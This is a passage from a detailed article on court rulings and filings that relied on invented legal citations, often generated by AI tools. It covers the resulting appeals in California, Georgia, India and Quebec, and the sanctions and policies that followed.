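Bonar's explanation fits this pattern, perhaps too neatly. She had a motive to blame the court record, and she had cited *Twigg* in her letter before it was in any court's record. She also knew that it came from an article someone had read out at dinner. The record can at most explain why she kept defending the case. In her second paper, she did use the order to defend it, referring to "the trial court's reliance on this established precedent". But Torres's lawyer had written the part of the order that relied on the case for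 the commissioner to sign.

Torres's lawyer may be the better example. *Twigg* was hurting her client, so she had good reason to look it up and attack it, yet she copied it into the order. The opinion does not give her reasons or the commissioner's, but both probably assumed *Twigg* was real.

A case from Fresno shows that Mixon is too optimistic in saying that laundering stops working "the moment anyone in the chain stops and checks".

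### H. C. v. Contreras

A judge who writes the ruling can still take an invented case from a brief. In 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge whom a California court had appointed to assist in a lawsuit, at first believed the false citations in one side's brief and "almost" put them into an order, according to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025). But he noticed that he could not verify some of them, and the law firms responsible had to pay $31,100.

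In Fresno, the other side had told the judge about the invented cases. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) concerns a boy born in 2016 whose separated parents shared custody. His mother, Bethany, asked for a domestic violence restraining order to protect him from his father, Rudy, who she said had hit him. Rudy denied abusing him. A doctor Bethany had hired thought an injury to the boy's neck was consistent with both abuse and Rudy's explanation. The two sides presented evidence over four days.

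Rudy's lawyer then filed a closing brief with two legal errors. One was a citation to *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005), in volume 15 of the fifth series of California's appeal reports, on what counts as "disturbing the peace". The case does not exist, and a 2005 case could not have appeared in the fifth series, which began in 2016. A real 2004 case of the same name is about a father's request to change a custody order.

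The other error was a misreading of section 6203 of the state's Family Code, which defines abuse. It lists four things:

1. intentionally or recklessly causing bodily injury, or trying to
2. sexual assault
3. putting someone in reasonable fear of imminent serious bodily injury
4. other behaviour that a court can prohibit under section 6320, which covers harassment and disturbing the peace

Any one of these is enough, but Rudy's lawyer wrote as if every case required the third, fear of imminent serious injury. On that reading, a mother who proved that a father had deliberately injured their son would still lose if she could not also prove that fear.

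Bethany's lawyer pointed out both errors before the judge, Irene Luna, ruled. In December 2024 Luna decided in Rudy's favour and repeated both errors.

The relevant part of her ruling is almost identical to the brief. The appeal judges noted that "Bethany" had become "Mother". Both texts have a space after the section sign in "§ 6320" but not in "§6203", which the judges took as a sign that the trial court may have copied and pasted the passage. The ruling also drops the word "objectively" from the passage's last sentence, which suggests that someone edited the text slightly but left in the case that Bethany's lawyer had reported as nonexistent.

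It is not known why. Bethany asked in time for a statement of decision, but Luna's court never responded. In such a statement, a California judge has to explain the facts and law behind a ruling, and preparing it gives the judge a chance to reconsider and make corrections.

Charlotin's database entry for the case reads "Lawyer, Judge", but the opinion does not mention AI. The appeal judges made no finding on how Rudy's lawyer got the citation or whether the trial judge used any AI tool. They did establish that the trial court took the passage from the brief, which it could have done without AI.

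On 28 May 2026 the appeal judges reversed the ruling and ordered that a different judge handle all further proceedings. By then, a ruling that misstated the law had held up Bethany's request for protection for seventeen months. The judges based the reversal on the missing statement of decision as well as the invented case. Their opinion is unpublished, so lawyers in other cases generally cannot cite it.

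### How the appeal courts dealt with the orders

| Case | Who wrote the false citation into the ruling | When the loser objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winner's lawyer | On appeal | Vacated, with a new hearing |
| *Campos and Munoz* | The loser's lawyer | On appeal, about a year after the hearing | Error forfeited, so the order stands |
| *Contreras* | The court, copying the winner's brief | Before the ruling | Reversed, with a new judge |

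California treats the error as an abuse of discretion, which places the fault in how the trial judge decided. In Georgia, Watkins was more concerned that appeal judges cannot review reasoning that relies on cases that do not exist.

Watkins thought the order's text was enough to show the error, so Shahid did not need a transcript. The California judges also found the error without one, but they would not consider Torres's other argument, about the test for pet custody, because the commissioner might have said something at the hearing that made any mistake harmless.

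The courts also differed on timing. Lynch had cited both fake cases to the trial court before it ruled, so Shahid's lawyer could perhaps have caught them then, but Watkins did not discuss whether that mattered. In *Campos and Munoz*, a similar missed chance decided the appeal, although the California judges described the circumstances as "highly unusual", and Torres's lawyer, besides keeping quiet, had written the order.

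Bethany's lawyer had objected at the right time, so forfeiture was not an issue. The judges in her case quoted the main holding of *Campos and Munoz* at length, and the rule helped Bethany in May, although it had not helped Torres in March.

### Should an invented case always mean reversal?

A month before the *Campos* ruling, Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, argued that California courts should reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority. Appellants must normally show prejudice, which roughly means that the error could well have changed the result. Mixon would drop that requirement for invented cases because they leave appeal judges unable to follow the trial judge's reasoning.

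The coachman in the title comes from a doctrine about decisions that are right for the wrong reason. He was drunk, but his passengers still got home. *The Butler Tetralogy*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, traces the phrase to a Georgia case of 1879.

The idea dates back to at least 1827. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote that year that a correct judgment "would certainly be affirmed" even if the judge's reasoning was unsound. California has the same rule. Its Supreme Court held in 1993 that a correct decision "will not be disturbed on appeal merely because given for a wrong reason", in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi.

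On this view, an invented case is like any other wrong reason for a ruling. Suppose a judge throws out a lawsuit for being a week late and cites a case that does not exist, but a real statute sets the same deadline. The appeal judges can read the statute themselves. Sending the case back would cost both sides money and lead to the same result. *Henry County Schools* seems to have been a similar case, except that the trial judge had reached the wrong answer. The appeal judges could decide for themselves whether the school district was immune.

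Mixon's argument is much stronger when a judge has to weigh evidence. The appeal judges in *Contreras* had not watched the four days of testimony, and they could not tell what the trial judge would have concluded from it if she had applied the right definition of abuse. Shahid's case also depended on how hard her husband had looked for her. In such cases there may be no correct answer for appeal judges to find on their own, because the law leaves the choice to the trial judge.

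But even a discretionary decision may rest on a second, independent ground. The commissioner in San Diego also found that Torres had no substantial relationship with the dog, and that finding did not depend on *Twigg*. If reversal had been automatic, Torres might have won a new hearing and then lost it for that reason.

The courts have not yet gone as far as Mixon. Watkins came closest, since he vacated the order without asking whether the result was right. The *Contreras* judges still applied a mild test of prejudice, reversing because the errors had sufficiently undermined their "confidence in the outcome". The *Campos* judges limited their holding to cases in which a judge relies on fictional authority "in material part", so a fake case mentioned only in passing might not count.

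The *Campos* judges gave two reasons for requiring parties to object in time. The requirement encourages people to report an error while the trial judge can still fix it, and it discourages gamesmanship. Without it, a lawyer who spotted a fake case could say nothing and bring it up only after losing. Automatic reversal would make that more tempting. A losing lawyer who drafted the order could even insert an invented case to guarantee a second try, though nobody has accused Torres's lawyer of that.

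Courts could apply both rules, with automatic reversal for anyone who objected in time. Mixon's proposal concerns prejudice, and his later article does not criticise the forfeiture ruling. The combination would probably not have changed the result in *Contreras* or *Campos and Munoz*. It would matter more when someone objected promptly, the judge ignored the warning, and there was good evidence that the judge would have reached the same result anyway.

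Forfeiture's weakness is that other people also have an interest in the order. Torres suffered for his lawyer's failure to check the citations, while Munoz, whose side had introduced the invented cases, kept her victory. The order still stands and still cites *Twigg* and *Teegarden*. An appeal court could at least require a corrected order without the false citations. Land (2026) did this for Georgia's Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, a murder case in which a prosecutor had largely written the trial court's ruling. The trial judge might still delete only the case names and keep the conclusion they supported.

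## 2025–2026: Rulings in which the error began with the decision-maker's own office

The false citations in *Shahid*, *Campos and Munoz* and *Contreras* reached the judges through the parties' papers. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings whose errors came from their own staff. Higher courts in India and Quebec have since dealt with similar errors by a trial judge, an arbitrator and a company-law tribunal.

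### Two rulings withdrawn on the same day

Shareholders sued the pharmaceutical company CorMedix in a New Jersey federal court, alleging that it had lied about one of its drugs. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals denied the company's request to dismiss the suit. Part of his opinion dealt with how shareholders can show that a company knew its statements were false.

Three weeks later CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent Neals a list of errors, which the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes in detail. The opinion had cited three cases in support of the shareholders in which the judges had dismissed the lawsuits. Neals cited one of them, *Dang v. Amarin* (2024), as applying a doctrine that companies can be assumed to know about problems with their main products, but the judge in that case had rejected the argument.

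The opinion also quoted sentences that the cited decisions do not contain, such as "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive." It attributed two more quotations to CorMedix or its chief executive, but nobody had alleged that they said these things.

Every error on the ABA Journal's list helped the shareholders. A chatbot can easily produce that pattern if someone asks it to support a conclusion, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*, but Neals has not described the prompts. Searching for the case names would have caught few of the errors. Two of the three misrepresented cases exist as cited, and the third seems to be a real 2025 decision from New Jersey that the opinion dated to 2021 and placed in New York.

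The other ruling was a temporary restraining order that Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued on 20 July 2025 against a new state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, later listed the order's errors in a letter to Wingate. The order misquoted the law it was blocking and named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case. It also made factual claims that the record did not support and referred to written statements by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The misquotation counts as fabricated authority, and the parties and witnesses count as invented facts.

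Both sides noticed the errors, according to the Clarke County Tribune, a Mississippi newspaper. The state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate on 22 July to correct the order. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request, although they had won.

On 23 July, Neals announced that his opinion had been "entered in error" and told the court clerk to remove it from the docket, the public record of the case. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version the same day. The Clarke County Tribune reported that he had backdated the new version to look like the original.

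### What the judges told the Senate

At first neither judge explained what had happened. Neals's office declined to comment. In an order of 1 August, Wingate called the mistakes "clerical", refused the state's request to put the original back on the docket, and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted".

On 6 October Grassley sent both judges a list of questions. He pointed out to Wingate that a lawyer in another case before the same court had recently cited nonexistent authorities. A magistrate judge had made that lawyer explain under oath how it happened and what would prevent it from happening again.

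The judges replied two weeks later through the head of the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers and the intern's law school already banned generative AI for research and drafting. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public documents from the docket. He did not explain why the summary included people who were not on the docket.

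Both judges said that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including a check with citation software. They wrote that this review had not happened because an early draft had been put on the docket by mistake. They described the mistake in nearly the same words, and neither said who had posted the draft or whether he had read it himself.

If the judges are right, nobody carried out the usual checks, so it is hard to know whether those checks would have caught the errors. Neals's reviewers would not have known that some of the research came from a chatbot, so they would have had no special reason to compare each quotation with its source. The citation-checking software in both chambers also uses AI, though the clerks are supposed to verify its results.

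Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review, but he did not describe the new steps. His policy covers AI that writes content, and he distinguished such AI from ordinary research tools with built-in AI that users cannot avoid. The written ban will last until the administrative office replaces its interim guidance of July 2025 with permanent rules. The intern had already broken an oral rule and the law school's policy, so the stronger review probably matters more than the written ban.

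Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. This makes it very difficult to cite a nonexistent case, but none of the errors Grassley listed was an invented case. To catch those errors, someone would have had to compare the order with the state law and the list of parties, which the second clerk may now do.

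When FedScoop asked about the case for *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*, Perplexity said it had never claimed to be completely accurate. It put its error rate that day at 1.84% and advised users to check its work.

Grassley also objected to how the judges had handled the record. In his letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the replacement opinion of 19 August, which again refused to dismiss the suit, did not mention the withdrawn one. In fact, Neals had acknowledged it in a footnote on page 10. Wingate wrote that no policy required him to mark the new order as corrected and that the docket showed the replacement.

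Both judges had removed the originals partly to keep people, including those without lawyers, from citing them. They had some reason to worry, because *Varghese* had easily got into Westlaw and Lexis. But removal also makes it harder for the public to see what went wrong. The original texts stayed in the public record only because lawyers had attached them to later filings.

Wingate also defended the word "clerical", saying he had meant that his staff failed to confirm some information, and that the legal reasoning and the result were sound. He did not respond to Grassley's comparison with the lawyer who had to explain under oath.

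### A trial judge in Vijayawada

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in the Indian city of Vijayawada cited four nonexistent rulings, one of them dated 1071, in a land dispute. The court had sent a lawyer, known as an advocate commissioner, to inspect the property. The defendants asked the judge to strike out the commissioner's report, accusing the commissioner of colluding with the plaintiffs and ignoring an instruction to bring a government surveyor. The judge refused and left the accusations for trial.

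The defendants could not find any of the four rulings and took the matter to the state's high court, which asked the judge for a report. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* summarises her answer. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and put the rulings it displayed in her order, believing they were genuine. She searched law journals and official databases only after the high court wrote to her, and found none of them. She promised to be more careful in future.

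The high court accepted her explanation and upheld her order in January 2026. In its view, an invented citation does not invalidate a decision if the judge stated and applied the law correctly. The court then cited real authority for her conclusion. India's Supreme Court had already held that a commissioner's report is evidence that the parties can contest and that does not bind the judge.

This is the right-for-the-wrong-reason doctrine from the American appeals, and it fits the case fairly well. The judge's order did the defendants limited harm because it only let the report stay in evidence until trial, where they could still question the commissioner.

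The Supreme Court of India disagreed almost at once. In its order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), two judges said that a decision based on fake rulings "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being, and asked the attorney general and the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to respond.

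*Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) covers the next hearing, on 5 May. The judges asked who is responsible when a judge's own research turns up nonexistent rulings. They did not want to ban AI, and they adjourned the case to 26 May. Shrivastava wrote that a litigant had cited the four rulings, but the trial judge's report shows that she had found them herself.

### The Montreal arbitration

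The two sides of a dispute can choose a private judge, called an arbitrator, and agree to accept the arbitrator's decision, called an award, as final. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns an award from August 2025. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) describes the judgment as Canada's first on a decision-maker's use of AI, rather than a party's.

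The Osman health centre houses adults in care under contract with Quebec's public health service. It claimed about C$1.2 million for places it said it had kept available without being paid. An agreement between the health ministry and the housing operators' association allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. The health service gave its final refusal in November 2021, and the association sent its notice in August 2024.

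The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. The association had argued that the 90-day limit was invalid because Quebec's Civil Code does not let a contract change the statutory time limit for suing. Jeanniot disagreed and cited an article, three court rulings and an earlier arbitration award.

None of the five exists. The reference numbers of the three rulings lead to unrelated decisions. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award does not exist. A decision with a similar number involves a 30-day deadline, but a statute set that deadline, so the decision would not have supported Jeanniot's point about contracts.

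In early November 2025, just before the three-month limit ran out, Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award. The judge, Martin Sheehan, first rejected their argument about the Civil Code. Quebec judges cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. It was also not clear that Jeanniot had got it wrong, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

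Sheehan annulled the award on the separate ground that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten names and were entitled to his own decision. The five invented sources were the only ones in Jeanniot's own reasoning, since the award's other cases appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded from this that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to review the result.

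Santé Québec, the public body that had won the arbitration, objected that the law does not list AI use as a reason to annul an award. Sheehan agreed but held that a serious breach of procedure was enough to annul it. Santé Québec also argued that he needed an expert witness to find that AI had been used. He replied that civil cases require only proof on a balance of probabilities, and that the documents proved the sources did not exist.

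The invented sources are strong evidence that Jeanniot did not check his citations, but weaker evidence that he let AI decide the case. He may have made his decision at the half-day hearing and used a chatbot only to find support for it. The judgment includes no explanation from him.

Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding. He quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it. Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had looked for real authorities, which was quite possible because another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question.

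Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He limited his ruling, saying that an award might survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned a minor point, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a legally correct decision.

### The Mumbai insolvency order

India's Supreme Court rejected any such exception less than three months later. The dispute was over a debt of 874 million rupees (roughly $10 million). The Jammu and Kashmir Bank had lent money to a company in the Essel group, and another, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loan. When the borrower stopped paying, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. Essel Infraprojects answered that a court-approved reorganisation had moved its liabilities to other companies.

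The tribunal ruled for the bank in August 2024, citing six Supreme Court decisions on whether the guarantee still applied. An appeal tribunal upheld the ruling in September 2025 and listed all six decisions without noticing anything wrong. According to Bar and Bench's *NCLT relied on "hallucinated citations" in its judgment*, the appeal judges only recorded that the lower tribunal had referred to those decisions. They based their own ruling on a clause in the guarantee under which it would survive a merger.

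Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel Infraprojects, appealed to the Supreme Court of India. In May 2026 her lawyer told the judges that most of the six decisions the tribunal had cited could not be verified. All six were attributed to the Supreme Court, so the judges checked them. They reported in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) that three did not exist. Two were real, but the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted from them were invented. The sixth had the reference number of a real decision with different parties, and its quoted paragraph was also invented.

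The bank swore that its lawyer had not cited the six decisions and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an interest in saying so. The judges mentioned no contrary evidence and treated the material as AI-generated, but they recorded no admission from the tribunal's members.

On 2 July 2026 the judges set aside both tribunals' orders. They held that a ruling that relies on fake precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fakes affected the result only indirectly. They compared the fakes to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They expressed no view on whether Essel Infraprojects owed the money, and told the Mumbai tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks.

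The court went further than Mixon's proposal for California, which covers decisions that rest on fabricated authority. It also seems to have overruled the Andhra Pradesh High Court's approach without discussing that case. A strict rule gives judges a good reason to check and means appeal courts don't have to guess how much an invented case mattered.

But in this case the rule delayed the bank by nearly two years, though the bank had apparently done nothing wrong. The guarantee's clause on mergers may well defeat Essel Infraprojects again. Singh also does not seem to have complained to the appeal tribunal about the citations, so under California's forfeiture rule she might have lost the right to raise them. The Indian judges did not discuss whether she had raised them too late.

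The two judges were less severe about the people responsible. In February they had called relying on fake rulings misconduct. In July they used that word only for lawyers who cite such rulings without checking, and called the same failure by a judge "a serious lapse". They told the Bar Council to set up a committee on disciplining lawyers but ordered nothing similar for tribunal members, even though the bank had sworn that none of its own lawyers was involved.

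### Admitted, found or alleged

| Decision | AI use | Evidence | Time until a party reported the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | Admitted | Neals's letter about his intern | 22 days |
| Mississippi restraining order | Admitted | Wingate's letter about his law clerk | 2 days |
| Vijayawada order | Admitted | The judge's report to the high court | Under six weeks |
| Montreal award | Found | Sheehan's inference from five nonexistent sources | About three months |
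| Mumbai insolvency order | Found | The Supreme Court's check of six citations, with the bank's affidavit | Apparently about 20 months |

In *Buckeye Trust*, AI use is still only alleged, because the tribunal never explained where its invented precedents came from. AI use in the two American rulings was also only alleged until October 2025. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* noted that Lichtman's letter to Neals did not mention AI. The public evidence of AI use in the CorMedix case was an anonymous source's remark to Reuters about a "temporary assistant".

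All three admissions came after someone in authority had asked, so there may be similar cases that nobody has asked about. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only "anecdotally" of cases in which judges had acted on suspected AI errors in court filings, and that it did not track them nationally.

### Telling a judge that the ruling is wrong

Opponents can read a lawyer's brief before the judge rules, but nobody outside the judge's office sees a draft decision. Quebec arbitrators must by law keep their deliberations secret, so Jeanniot could not have shown the parties his draft. The first outsiders to read a decision's citations are therefore the people it already binds. Wingate's order misquoted a state law, and it was blocking that law before anyone could point out the error.

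Correction then depends on someone willing to speak up, usually the side that lost. The winner has little reason to question a ruling in its favour, although the Mississippi plaintiffs did cooperate. The loser has a motive but may have to keep appearing before the same judge. Lichtman was careful to write that CorMedix was only pointing out the problems, not asking Neals to reconsider, and the company got the same result in August. A person without a lawyer might have hesitated to tell a federal judge that his quotations were fake.

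The litigant also cannot make the judge explain the error. A judge can order a lawyer to account for a false citation under oath, as Wingate's court did that September. When the state asked Wingate for clarification, he refused, and he explained himself only after a powerful senator wrote to him. The Vijayawada judge had to answer within weeks because India's high courts supervise the trial courts below them.

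In the meantime, other people may rely on the ruling. Neals wrote that his quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". But before he withdrew the opinion, lawyers for shareholders suing another drug company had cited it to their own judge. They agreed to withdraw the citation after that company's lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

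## 2025–2026: Prosecutors, police and government lawyers who cited invented law

Police and government lawyers often go to court to defend the use of state power over a particular person, such as keeping a suspect's property, holding someone in jail or preserving a conviction. Since 2025, some have cited invented law in these cases.

### The police in Hadera and Birmingham

In May 2025 the Israeli police tried to keep a suspect's phone by citing sections of law that did not exist. The suspect, Ibrahim Mahajneh, was under investigation for money laundering, embezzlement and tax fraud, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case* reports that he had first agreed to let the police hold the phone until 2026. Two months later he asked for it back, saying his shop had been robbed and he needed the phone to get into its security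 system. The police agreed, then changed their minds, and he petitioned the magistrate's court in Hadera.

The police relied on two sections of law in a written response. Mahajneh's lawyer, Tamir Kalderon, told the judge at the hearing that the sections did not exist and that he suspected ChatGPT had produced the response. The police representative immediately withdrew the response and said that whoever wrote it had acted "in good faith" and made a mistake, but he did not say how the mistake had happened.

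The judge, Ehud Kaplan, wrote that he had been wrong to think he had seen everything in 30 years on the bench. He had searched Google for the wording of one of the supposed laws and found nothing. He still let the police keep the phone, without relying on the invented sections. But if Mahajneh gave them an empty phone, they had to copy onto it the data he had said he needed.

An English police force made a similar mistake with an invented fact. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised a Birmingham safety committee on whether to admit fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match at Aston Villa. The police cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had supplied the false information. The committee kept the fans out.

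A false football match is easier to check than a false law, because anyone can look up a club's past results. The match was also only one piece of evidence, and without it the committee still had the power to restrict attendance and the police could still give other reasons for concern. In Hadera, the two invented sections were supposed to be the legal basis for refusing to return the phone. If Kalderon had not objected, an officer could have copied them into the next response about someone else's phone.

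### Payne v. State

In Georgia, a prosecutor's invented citations became part of a court order in a murder case. In May 2019 Hannah Payne, then 21, saw Kenneth Herring leave the scene of a minor traffic accident near Atlanta. She called 911, chased him for about a mile and shot him. Payne testified that Herring had shot himself while they struggled over her gun. In December 2023 a jury convicted her of murder and false imprisonment, and she was sentenced to life plus 13 years.

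Payne asked the trial court for a new trial, arguing that her lawyer had defended her badly by not claiming that she was making a citizen's arrest or protecting other people. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request and wrote a 37-page proposed order denying it. On 12 September 2025 the judge, Jewel Scott, signed a 33-page version.

Payne appealed to the state's highest court. Her appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, did not notice the problems with the citations, but the judges did. They waited until both sides had finished their arguments on 18 March 2026 to raise them. Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point at issue.

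Peterson asked whether the citations had been in Leslie's draft. She said she did not believe so, and that the order "was revised" after she prepared it. He replied that she had cited the same nonexistent cases in her own brief to the trial court. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared her draft with the signed order and found the same number of citations in both. Fleischman also apologised and admitted, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief".

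Two days later the court ordered Leslie to explain nine faulty citations in Scott's order. According to the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), she acknowledged on 27 March that she had used AI to draft her briefs to the trial court and the proposed order, and that nobody had independently verified the citations it generated. She identified twelve more faulty citations in those briefs. She also withdrew nine authorities from the brief she had filed in the Supreme Court in December 2025, three months after Scott's ruling.

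The judges then found another misrepresented case, *Hamm v. State*, in both Leslie's briefs and Scott's order. The Initial Report's *When False Law Became a Court Order* (2026), an unsigned timeline based largely on court papers, places it in the order's discussion of citizen's arrest. If that is right, the order addressed one of the central questions in Payne's appeal with a case that did not support the ruling.

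On 5 May 2026 the court vacated Scott's order and sent the case back for a new order that neither side's lawyers may write. It suspended Leslie from practising before the Supreme Court for six months and required twelve extra hours of legal training before she could return. She can still practise in Georgia's other courts unless the State Bar takes its own action. The court did not criticise Scott by name, but it urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully because the lawyers might have used AI.

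The judges all agreed about Leslie but were divided on whether to admonish the district attorney's office as well. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, wrote that an elected district attorney must be able to rely on staff, who each take an oath. The district attorney, Tasha Mosley, had also apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

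It is unclear what policy the office had before this. According to The Initial Report, Mosley told a television station there was "a clear policy that AI should not be used". But her letter to the court promised to expand the office's internet and social media policies "to specifically address the use of artificial intelligence", which suggests the written rules had not covered it.

The court did not discuss forfeiture, although Payne's side had failed to object to the citations either before Scott or on appeal. In *Campos and Munoz*, Torres lost his appeal because he objected too late. The Georgia judges also did not ask whether Scott would have reached the same result using real law, so their approach is close to Mixon's rule of automatic reversal. But they ordered only a new ruling on whether Payne should get another trial, so her conviction stands for now.

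It is unclear whether the trial court has issued that ruling. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) reported in October that judges in Cherokee County, also in the Atlanta area, had cited the case when they adopted a disclosure rule for AI-assisted filings.

### Kjoller and the Nevada County briefs

Nevada County, California, had a problem with several briefs at once. In August 2025, Kyle Kjoller was in jail there awaiting trial on firearms charges. Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit legal group, filed a habeas corpus petition for him, asking a court to decide whether his detention was lawful.

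Madison Maxwell, a prosecutor in her first job after law school, answered the petition on 4 September and declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of her answer were true. She cited three cases that did not exist. *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, by Kjoller's lawyers (Santina, White and colleagues, 2026), traced the volume and page numbers to unrelated rulings, including one about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Maxwell also cited a section of the California constitution that had nothing to do with her argument.

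When Kjoller's lawyers reported the false cases, Maxwell replied that "the errored citations belong to real cases". She told one of the lawyers that she had been reading those cases for other motions and had confused them because she had several browser tabs open, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. The lawyers pointed out that this didn't explain why a criminal prosecutor would be reading about the employment status of a scooter company's worker.

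False citations also appeared in three other criminal cases. Maxwell wrote the briefs in two of them, and a different prosecutor wrote the brief in Kalen Turner's case.

| Defendant | What the prosecutors opposed | Who reported the errors | Time from report to withdrawal or full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Excluding evidence | The trial judge | Same day |
| McGrath | Treatment in place of prosecution | The defence | 67 days |
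| Kjoller | The challenge to his detention | The defence | 163 days |
| Mosley | Treatment in place of prosecution | The defence | 64 days |

The times come from Santina and colleagues, who were asking for sanctions but based their count on the filing dates.

The Turner hearing on 28 August 2025 should have prevented the later errors, because the judge warned Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, about AI hallucinations. Stuart later swore that the office had immediately told its lawyers not to rely on AI. Maxwell filed the Kjoller answer a week after the hearing and the Mosley brief a week after that. In November she filed amended briefs for McGrath and Mosley that still contained some of the errors. Four days later Stuart told the trial court that the errors "have been corrected".

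The office also pressured the people reporting the problem. Stuart asked Kjoller's public defender to withdraw the request for sanctions and later emailed him a list of rules that the request might have broken. She added that any similar motion "may warrant closer scrutiny". The defence took this as a threat. Stuart denied this and said she had only been answering a question.

In November 2025 the district attorney, Jesse Wilson, admitted that a prosecutor had used AI in the Turner case but blamed human error for the mistakes in the Kjoller and McGrath cases, according to Government Technology's *California Prosecutor Says AI Caused Errors in Criminal Case*.

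By then Kjoller's petition had partly succeeded despite the false citations. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026) explains that the appeal court had sent the trial court a notice warning that it might grant the petition without a full hearing. The trial court reversed itself and held a new bail hearing. The appeal court then dismissed the petition because there was nothing left to decide, and refused to consider sanctions. Kjoller was later found guilty of several firearms charges.

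His lawyers took the question of sanctions to the California Supreme Court. Secondary accounts differ on what it ordered. The California Appellate Law Podcast described the result as an order for "a referee investigation". JD Supra's *California Courts Send Clear Message* called it a recommendation to appoint a referee, someone who takes evidence and reports findings to the court.

The order, in the California Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Minutes* (2026) for 14 January, is narrower than either account. The justices required the appeal court to cancel its refusal and to order the district attorney to explain why the appeal court should not impose sanctions, and said that the appeal court "may appoint a referee". They did not impose sanctions, find that anyone had used AI or require an investigation.

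Wilson conceded in his February response that the Kjoller answer had "all the markings" of AI errors and that his office had not been "fully prepared" for the risks, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*. The office said it had reviewed 18 months of briefs and found only "minor or non-substantive" citation problems elsewhere, none apparently due to AI. Kjoller's lawyers objected that the office had not said how it did the review or which briefs had the problems. They had good reason to want someone else to check, since the office had denied for months that it used AI in Kjoller's case.

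*AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CalMatters, reported the account Maxwell gave that August. She swore that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise. Maxwell said she had used AI to edit her documents and did not know that it could insert nonexistent cases. But she could not say which errors came from AI, from her own drafting or from the effects of diabetes. She also had reason to blame the office, because she was arguing against being sanctioned. The office did not immediately respond to CalMatters.

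Days later the appeal court moved to appoint a referee. CalMatters reported that it had appointed a judge, but Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* says only that the court announced its intention to appoint one. The most important open question is whether other briefs contain false citations. Maxwell told a judge in November 2025 that she had copied one "from another brief", and by March 2026 the office had not identified that brief.

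### The Justice Department in North Carolina and Michigan

Lawyers for the US Justice Department have had similar trouble in federal court. Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel and experienced military lawyer, represented himself in a lawsuit against the Defense Department over its military health plan's limits on GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. In late 2025 he asked the court to add documents to the record of how the department had made its decision. Rudy Renfer, a federal prosecutor defending the department, filed a brief opposing the request.

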